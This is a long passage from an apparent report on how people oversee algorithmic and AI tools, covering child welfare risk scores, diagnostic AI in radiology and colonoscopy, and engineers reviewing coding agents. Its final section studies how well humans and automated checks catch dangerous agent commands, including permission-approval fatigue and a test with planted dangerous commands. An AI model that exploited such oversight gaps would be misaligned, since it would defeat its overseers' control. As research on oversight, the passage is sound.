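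Screeners also considered who was calling and why. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to the caller may recognise a feud, but the tool has only the number of reports and, since 2018, a broad category for each allegation.

The call alone would not have been enough to correct the fault's effects, because a caller may know nothing about a family's past. But the screeners could still open the original records, which contained the events the software had missed. Screeners normally searched the records before seeing the score, unlike the Dutch intelligence officers, who looked for reasons after seeing a forecast.

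Colleagues provided another check. Officially, one screener and one supervisor handle each report, but staff work in an open office and discuss puzzling scores with each other. One supervisor described conversations in which staff agreed that nothing in the allegations seemed to justify a score of 19. Discussion can also lead a group into error, and the study did not compare decisions that staff had discussed with those they had not. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, where teams had to consult the score together and then deliberate until they were unanimous.

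Many screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this experience might have mattered and asked whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This gives some reason for concern, since newcomers may defer more to the tool. But senior workers were also far more likely to investigate at any given score, and some of those investigations may have been unnecessary.

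The workforce has changed since the fault. Four of the nine screeners researchers interviewed in 2021 had never done the job without the tool. Some may have learned how to judge cases from colleagues or in other social work jobs, but the results from 2016 and 2017 cannot show how well these four would notice a wrong score.

### Guessing the score and pressure to agree

Because screeners knew so little about the model, they tried to work out how it scored families. After reading a family's records, they would sometimes bet on the score before it appeared. Some ran the tool without a particular relative, then with that relative included, and compared the results. Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners often guessed the score accurately but that scores still surprised them.

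Guessing the score first is useful because a screener who expects a 7 and gets an 18 has a reason to look again. But the score may not match the danger the child is in, so she could become good at predicting it without becoming better at judging families. Her theories about the model could also be wrong, and DHS had given her little to correct them with.

Opacity may even have helped the staff avoid the tool's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that displaying the facts behind each score might have exposed the false zeros. It might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the original records, and they would then have missed more errors. The study cannot show which effect would have been stronger. In Burrell's terms, the tool was opaque to its users mainly because of secrecy and lack of training, and independent access to the records partly made up for both.

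Screeners had the authority to depart from the score, and many used it, but they had less freedom in practice than the rules suggest. In its summary of the interviews, Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also thought that managers discounted their feedback about the tool, and their knowledge of its mistakes had little influence on the people who could change it.

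### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff reduced or increased the tool's racial disparities. They compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy under which the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and closed all other cases. Under that policy, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Under the staff's decisions, it was 9 points higher.

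DHS then told the researchers that some of the data were unsuitable and sent them a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
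| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held after the correction. The hypothetical policy would have investigated more children of both races than the staff did, so the comparison is imperfect. But the racial gap would still have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory label, so the lower cut-off does not explain the whole difference. Staff largely prevented the tool from widening the gap, but they left it close to what it had been before.

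The new data also reversed a result about accuracy. The original analysis found that the tool alone would have been more accurate than the staff (51.0 versus 46.5 per cent), but on the new data the staff were more accurate (50.4 versus 48.4 per cent). Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer claim to know which was more accurate. Their measure counts an investigation as correct if someone reported the child again within two months or the child went into foster care within two years. The decision to investigate can affect both outcomes, so the measure cannot show what would have happened if the tool had decided.

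Most of the staff had not set out to reduce disparities, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They described the reduction as a side effect of looking at each case as a whole. One worker thought a parent's time in prison ten years earlier had no bearing on the present report. A model that treats any criminal record as a sign of risk will score that parent higher, and if the police have arrested more people in Black neighbourhoods, it will disproportionately raise Black families' scores.

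The tool may also have made the staff's own decisions more equal. Rittenhouse (2026) reports that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. Allegheny County DHS, citing an earlier version of this research, reports that the gap in investigations among the highest-risk cases fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. That research accounted for other changes over the same period by using cases the tool could not affect as a comparison group.

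The two findings are compatible because Cheng's team compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. Both results could be true if the staff and the tool corrected some of each other's errors. A smaller gap is not always fairer, since children in one group may face greater danger, but neither finding supports leaving the decision to the tool.

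### When caseworkers spend their overrides

Studies of overrides usually treat each case separately. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, instead treat overrides as a limited budget, so that a caseworker who uses one today has fewer left for later. In their model, a rule gives a housing place to the needier of two households. An override gives it to the other household, which is worthwhile if that household would benefit more. The caseworker should override only if the extra benefit, Δ, is large enough:

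Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

τ is the number of decisions left, including the present one, and k is the number of overrides left. V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining decisions, so the right-hand side is the value of saving an override for later. Suppose she has two decisions and one override left, and the next case has an even chance of offering no extra benefit and otherwise offers an average of 10. Saving the override is then worth 5, so she should use it today only for a benefit of at least 5.

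The best timing depends on how the benefits of overriding vary across cases. If a few cases offer enormous benefits, she should save her overrides for them. If most benefits are of similar size, she gains little by waiting and should override more routinely. Measuring the benefits in different units doesn't change which cases she should override, because the threshold changes in proportion.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing without advice from an algorithm. The researchers used a small decision tree to reconstruct the caseworkers' usual practice and counted any departure from it as an override. Some of these departures may just be errors in the reconstruction.

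Caseworkers sometimes sent a household to a shelter when the usual practice pointed to transitional housing. The odds of this were about 5 per cent lower for every additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of an override of either kind were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The model can explain both patterns, but the researchers acknowledge that weekend staff shortages or a different mix of cases on Mondays could also explain the Monday increase.

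This is not evidence about how Allegheny screeners behave, and a fixed budget is a simplification. But overrides take up staff time there too. A supervisor has to document her reasons for closing a mandatory case, and an investigator has to carry out each additional investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the overall share of cases investigated stayed at 45 per cent because the county was already investigating as many as it could. If overrides depend partly on how busy the office is, a fall in their number may reflect a shortage of investigators rather than an improvement in the tool.

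### The tool today and the objections to it

DHS still uses the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and has advised other authorities considering similar models. But the rules have changed since the fault. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" makes closure the default. Supervisors can change either default, and DHS says they regularly do.

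The low-risk default makes the results from 2016 and 2017 a less reliable guide to how screeners would perform today. Screeners performed best when a score was too low, and low scores then came with no preselected decision. A similar fault today could also cause the software to propose closing the case, and a supervisor would have to reverse that choice.

DHS argues that fears about the tool are largely unfounded and that unaided judgement was worse. It reports that before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. This argument is partly circular, because the tool's own score defines which cases count as high or low risk. Evidence from later outcomes is mixed. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) found that the share of investigated children who went on to receive services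 fell by 20 per cent after the tool's introduction. The share also fell by 18 per cent among children whose cases the county had to investigate by law, where the tool played no part, so other policy changes probably caused most of the fall.

Critics object to making screeners responsible for correcting the tool's flaws. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes the irony that screeners now reduce the biases of a tool the county adopted to reduce theirs. Doing so adds to their work, and it succeeds only while they have the time and knowledge to disagree with the tool. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, studied another American child welfare agency for eight months and concluded that relying heavily on algorithms to serve bureaucratic processes can damage workers' discretion. The Allegheny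 results may therefore not hold in an agency with fewer staff or stricter managers.

The objection partly holds even in Allegheny County. Screeners compensated for many of the wrong scores in individual cases, but the fault lasted almost a year and a half. A screener who overrode a score could not tell whether the software had miscounted or the call had added new information. Someone would have had to examine the overrides together and compare the scores with the original records to see that the same false zeros kept appearing.

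## Hospitals: doctors who cannot see how a diagnostic tool reasons

When a risk score surprised the call screeners in Allegheny County, they could check the family's records. Radiologists, who interpret medical images, can similarly check a patient's scan when a diagnostic tool gives an unexpected result. Unlike the police and welfare cases, medicine also has a measurement of how well professionals work without AI after they have become used to it.

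### Three departments with equally opaque tools

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours there and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists worked in three departments, which diagnosed lung cancer, breast cancer and delayed bone growth in children. Each department had a tool that gave results without reasons. Because the tools were based on neural networks, their opacity came mainly from complexity, in Burrell's terms.

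Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. In all three departments, the result differed from their opinion in most cases, which made them less certain.

The lung specialists were checking CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A CT scan shows the chest as a long series of cross-sections. The tool circled suspected nodules, often in places the doctor had not marked. The doctor would then zoom in, change the contrast, scroll through the neighbouring images and compare earlier scans. A white spot that continues from one image to the next is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. One doctor found three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

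Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices", meaning ways for experts to relate a tool's claim to their own knowledge. The term is slightly misleading, because the doctors never learned why the tool had drawn a circle and only checked whether they could see a nodule there themselves.

The breast specialists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per case. Their tool marked suspicious spots on the mammogram, which they usually glanced at and dismissed. Many marks were on scars or calcium deposits that they had already judged harmless. They also refused to be reassured when the tool left a worrying area unmarked, and one said that a missing mark could not justify cancelling a biopsy. One radiologist called a patient back about an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who studied the new images judged it benign. The tool may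 have been right, but nobody yet knew how the patient's health would develop.

The third group estimated a child's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave an age in years and months, and the doctors could not tell how it had reached such a precise figure or which bones it had considered. One doctor judged a boy's bone age to be between eight and nine, but the tool's estimate was close to ten. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

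Some of these disagreements may not have affected the diagnosis. In published tests, the bone-age tool matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95 per cent of cases, and two people can agree on that verdict while differing over the exact age. The software could have produced a map of the areas on the X-ray that most affected its estimate, but the hospital had not installed this feature. The map might have helped, although explanations did not increase Dutch police officers' trust in crime forecasts.

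### What the lung specialists had that the others lacked

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the lung specialists regularly used the tool's results:

- They thought the tool noticed things they missed. When it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist put the case aside, telephoned a technician and only reluctantly finished without it.
- They were willing to spend extra time on checking, although they were busy too. The breast specialists had even less time and thought the marks were not worth it.
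- A CT scan offers many images and settings to explore, whereas the bone-age doctors had a single X-ray.

The three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why the doctors responded differently. But the departments differed in their diseases, workloads and images, so the study cannot show which difference mattered most. It also does not report how long the checks took.

All the radiologists kept their authority to decide, but when the tool disagreed with them, the breast specialists had little practical opportunity to investigate and the bone-age doctors had little evidence to go on. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when professionals accept or ignore results without relating them to their own knowledge, the arrangement is close to automation. This describes blind acceptance better than it describes most of the breast and bone-age doctors in their study, who ignored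 the tool and decided the case by their own judgement. The result was wasted time and perhaps a missed warning.

It is also unclear whether the lung specialists made better diagnoses. A doctor who studies a circled area closely may find a real nodule or may convince herself that she sees one. The researchers had no record of patients' later health to compare with the doctors' first and final opinions.

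### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of supervising a machine in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before hospitals had such tools. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they then leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate, and to take over when something goes wrong.

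An emergency takes more skill than ordinary operation, but an operator who only watches the controls gets no practice using them. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. They also acquire that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore now be inexperienced. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

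Citing experiments on attention, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if managers installed the computer because it decides better than a person, she wrote, the person monitoring it has "an impossible task", with no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

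Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the radiologists. They made a full diagnosis before they saw the tool's result, so they kept practising diagnosis, but the extra work was a problem. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The breast specialists had much the same complaint.

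She also thought that anyone who has to check a computer's decisions in detail must be able to follow its methods, even if a faster method exists. The lung specialists' experience qualifies this, because the scan gave them separate evidence to check the result against even though they could not follow the method.

The use of AI in colonoscopy is closer to the situation she feared. The AI marks suspected growths on the video while the doctor is still searching, so a doctor who uses it gets less practice searching alone.

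### Before and after AI in four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after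 AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After introduction, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The doctors' adenoma detection rate on AI-free days was six percentage points lower than their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5 points. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

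A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. They still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

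The rate with AI on was also lower than the rate before the centres adopted AI. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the tool could not make up for it. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered both later rates. A comparison group of centres that never adopted AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They still performed nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, so they had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such a tool become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. A lapse of attention could appear within three months and might disappear just as quickly, unlike the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

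### Replies and later studies

Budzyń and Romańczyk at first told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". But in December 2025, when they and a co-author replied to letters about the study, they described it as a way to generate hypotheses and said that trials had to determine whether the effect was genuine.

In one of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. Doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without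 AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. The Polish study did not test whether doctors had improved at anything else, so it gives no evidence of reallocation. It also casts doubt on regular practice without AI as a remedy, since these doctors already worked without it on many days.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, whose letter appeared beside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, worried more about how doctors search. They cited an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They think this implies that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching systematically.

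Later studies have not confirmed the Polish result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. It used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

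| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, but its own interval is 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a modest decline.

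The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI altogether in the last phase, while the Polish doctors switched back and forth. The Norwegian average could therefore have hidden a brief lapse after the AI was removed. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

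In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. The hospital excluded examinations by novices, so the study provides little evidence about people who learn the job with AI from the start, like the later generations of operators Bainbridge mentioned.

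Deskilling from medical AI therefore remains a plausible risk. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study.

### When doctors with AI do better

Far more evidence shows that AI helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, a survey of the field, reports that AI reduced the share of missed growths in tandem trials, where each patient has two examinations in succession and researchers can count what the first one missed.

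Budzyń and colleagues warn that if doctors who regularly use AI become worse without it, the comparison group in an ordinary trial will perform poorly and the tool will look more useful than it is. A study of American veterans' hospitals is less open to this objection because it compared whole hospitals. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that it covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, with AI at 42 randomly selected facilities and 97 others for comparison. Detection rose significantly with AI, whatever the doctor's skill level. Yet the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing, and Budzyń and colleagues note in their reply that many observational studies also found no benefit.

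The way doctors use a tool may matter as well. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) describes a study in which doctors with ChatGPT solved cases no better than doctors without it, while the chatbot alone did better than both. In a follow-up, the researchers told some doctors to read the AI's opinion first and others to give it their own working diagnosis and ask for a second opinion. Forming an opinion first, as the radiologists did, may help preserve a doctor's skill, but in this experiment both groups now diagnosed more accurately.

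These results are compatible with Bainbridge's argument. A tool can improve every examination in which it works and still leave the doctor less prepared for when it fails. Whether it is still worth using depends on how often it fails, how much the doctor's own skill has declined, and whether the hospital can postpone the examination.

### From the clinic to police and welfare work

Colonoscopy is unusually easy to study because doctors perform the same task many times, a laboratory can confirm what they remove, and a lower detection rate among similar patients is a sign of poorer work. Other parts of medicine are harder to study. The breast specialists often did not learn how their patients fared, and the bone-age doctors had only a book of standard images for comparison.

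In police and welfare work, officials may never learn whether they were right. If a county closes a report about a neglected child, the neglect may continue unseen. If the Spanish police protect a woman and her former partner stays away, nobody can tell whether he would have attacked her. Officials' judgement could therefore deteriorate for years with no figure like the adenoma rate to reveal it, and officials who complain of deskilling cannot easily prove it. Researchers could ask a panel of experienced colleagues to assess the same cases, but the panel might share the officials' mistakes.

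Facial recognition is the closest match to colonoscopy, because an identity check usually shows whether the officer was right. The Metropolitan Police could compare how well officers match faces before they start using the system and a year later. Planting false alerts during ordinary shifts would need more care. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often, so officers would need to know that some alerts were tests.

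The skills differ too. Finding a polyp depends largely on visual attention, so the colonoscopy results cannot show how quickly an officer would lose the ability to judge a threat. Spanish officers still practise interviewing the woman and grading the violence. They get less practice at combining the facts into an overall estimate of danger, the skill they need to recognise that a VioGén score is too low.

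The radiology findings apply more easily to other settings because they agree with what happened there. Call screeners in Allegheny County also corrected an opaque tool by consulting separate evidence, and Dutch intelligence officers could not find a reason for a red square on a map. But a doctor can return to a scan and find the same information, whereas a call screener may be unable to reach an anonymous caller again, and a record that a colleague has already reduced to categories may lack the detail she needs to check.

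## Software teams: engineers who review the work of AI agents

The radiologists formed their own opinion of a scan before they looked at the tool's result. Software engineers who work with AI agents often have no such opinion, because they read the code only after the agent has written it. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running commands. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of proposed code changes at one software company carried a label attributing them to AI.

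### From a request to a merge

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery, and an engineer asks an agent to fix this. The agent reads the relevant files and may propose a plan, which she can accept or reject. Before it runs a command, it may have to show her the text and wait for her to click to allow or refuse it. The agent then edits the code and runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the software gives the expected results.

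The finished work becomes a pull request, a proposal to change the team's shared code. It shows the old and new lines, with a description that the agent may also have written. More tests run automatically, and another AI program may review the change. A colleague can then comment, ask for revisions or approve it. When someone merges the pull request, the change becomes part of the shared code. If the change causes trouble, the team can revert it, which restores the earlier version.

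Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used an AI model to read the sessions and classify the decisions.

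### More code than reviewers could discuss

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a medium-sized company that makes customer support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company gave the researchers records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis.

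Developers produced an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not explain the whole increase. In the study's main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, AI use is associated with about 1.5 times the earlier output. This estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

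The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to deal with. The kind of review also changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
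| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The steady number of comments suggests that reviewers had little more attention to give, although a reviewer may also approve a change without comment because she read it closely and found nothing wrong.

Some reviewers did examine AI's work more closely. Pull requests with the AI label drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They did not go through more rounds of revision. The labelled changes may have been more complicated, so the extra time was not necessarily a response to AI.

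Reviewers kept their authority to reject a change but had less time to exercise it. He et al. found that the company kept pace mainly by sending fewer changes through a review with comments rather than by reviewing each one faster.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts also fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if the code had failed often and visibly, the teams would have reverted more of it.

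The merge rate is a poor measure of how well people review. If ten of every 100 changes are bad and reviewers stop nine of them, they merge the other 91, one of which is bad. If 20 of every 100 are later bad and reviewers still stop nine, they still merge 91, but 11 of those are bad.

The revert rate can fall even when a team is undoing more changes than before. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer's reverts had grown by a factor of 1.4 and her total pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so the share of reverts fell. The rate also misses faults that engineers repair with a new change instead of a revert, and some faults, such as code that is hard to maintain, may not cause trouble for months.

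He and colleagues looked for such repairs too. In the week after merging a change with the AI label, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. This evidence is reassuring but weak, because the records did not show which code each fix repaired.

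The company could learn more by asking experienced engineers to examine a random sample of the changes that reviewers approved without comment. The engineers should not know whether a person or an agent wrote each change. The number of serious faults they found would measure what the first reviewers had missed.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Approving an agent's commands is a quicker and more repetitive kind of oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. As with VioGén, a high rate of agreement does not show whether people checked before agreeing, and most commands are probably harmless.

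Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. A plan gives them a chance to say what they want, whereas a command is often a technical detail. They may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so comparing the rates at which they reject plans and commands does not directly show how carefully they check each.

Anthropic ran a test that could separate agreement from inattention. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Testers who clicked through quickly may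 have reached 50 requests sooner, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. It missed only six that a tester had refused, so using both checks would have stopped 943. This is evidence against the idea that a person adds safety by approving every step.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many customers from 14 August 2026, so it had an interest in the comparison. It did not report how many harmless commands the check had blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous one. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the check still let 11 per cent of the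 dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupted when something seemed unusual. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the work and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention.

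Growing trust may not fully explain the increase in automatic approval. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, notes that the default settings at the time required users to approve each action, so some may simply have adjusted the product to their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start. According to gu-log, interventions among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so the drop does not show that the staff had become less careful.

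### Learning a new library with AI

The colonoscopy studies examined whether doctors lose a skill they already have. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers who use AI learn less of what they would need to check its work.

In one experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution, and everyone could search the web. Afterwards, they all took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library.

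The group with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with AI was not significantly faster, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

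The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Participants without AI got more practice at it, typically running into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think that solving these problems alone helped people learn.

How participants used AI also seemed to matter. Four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who wrote the code themselves and asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

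The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses the experiment to distinguish experts who lose a skill from novices who never gain it. However, the participants were novices only with Trio; more than half had programmed for at least seven years. Those who used AI learned less about one library in about an hour, which is not evidence that beginners who use AI never learn to debug. The quiz also did not include reviewing an agent's pull request. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less participation, but they did not test this.

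### What engineers share with police officers

The software company's engineers faced pressure to handle a high volume of work, as police and welfare workers do. English social workers closed cases to meet deadlines. The engineers' target was based on the number of merged changes, not the attention each one received, so the figure could improve while human review declined.

Standard formats also appear in software teams, in a milder form. A study by He and colleagues could sort 78 per cent of pull requests with the AI label by their titles and other markers, compared with 63 per cent of the rest, because AI tools write more regular titles. Regular titles make the work easier to count, but they are not evidence that the code is good.

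Engineers also risk relying on the agent's own account of what it did. In the online shop example, an agent that has misunderstood the delivery charge could make the same mistake in the code, the description and the test. A reviewer who reads the description and sees that the test passed has not checked the charge independently. She is then in a similar position to the Dutch staff who judged the danger to Linda van der Giesen from a one-page report.

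But the reviewer can run the shop's software, place a test order and see what it charges for delivery, as often as she likes and without harming a customer. Police analysts cannot replay a street encounter to see what the officer left out. Running the code is only a partial check, because the reviewer may not think to try the kind of order that fails, and it takes time she may not have.

Many engineers can also choose their tools. Of the 564 developers in He and colleagues' main sample, 113 never used the company's two main AI tools, according to the company's usage records. However, 36 of those 113 submitted at least one change with the AI label. Other employers allow less choice. The researchers mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

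An engineer who cannot follow how the model arrived at a piece of code can still read the code. People without that training are less able to do so, and more of them now use coding agents. Anthropic counted 29 per cent of code-producing sessions by people in other occupations as verified successes, close to the 34 per cent for people in software jobs. Its evidence for success included passing tests and saved changes, which may be little help in detecting hidden faults. Knowledge of the subject can partly make up for not being able to read code. An accountant may notice that a program has mishandled an unusual month-end payment, but probably not that it has left the accounts open to intruders.

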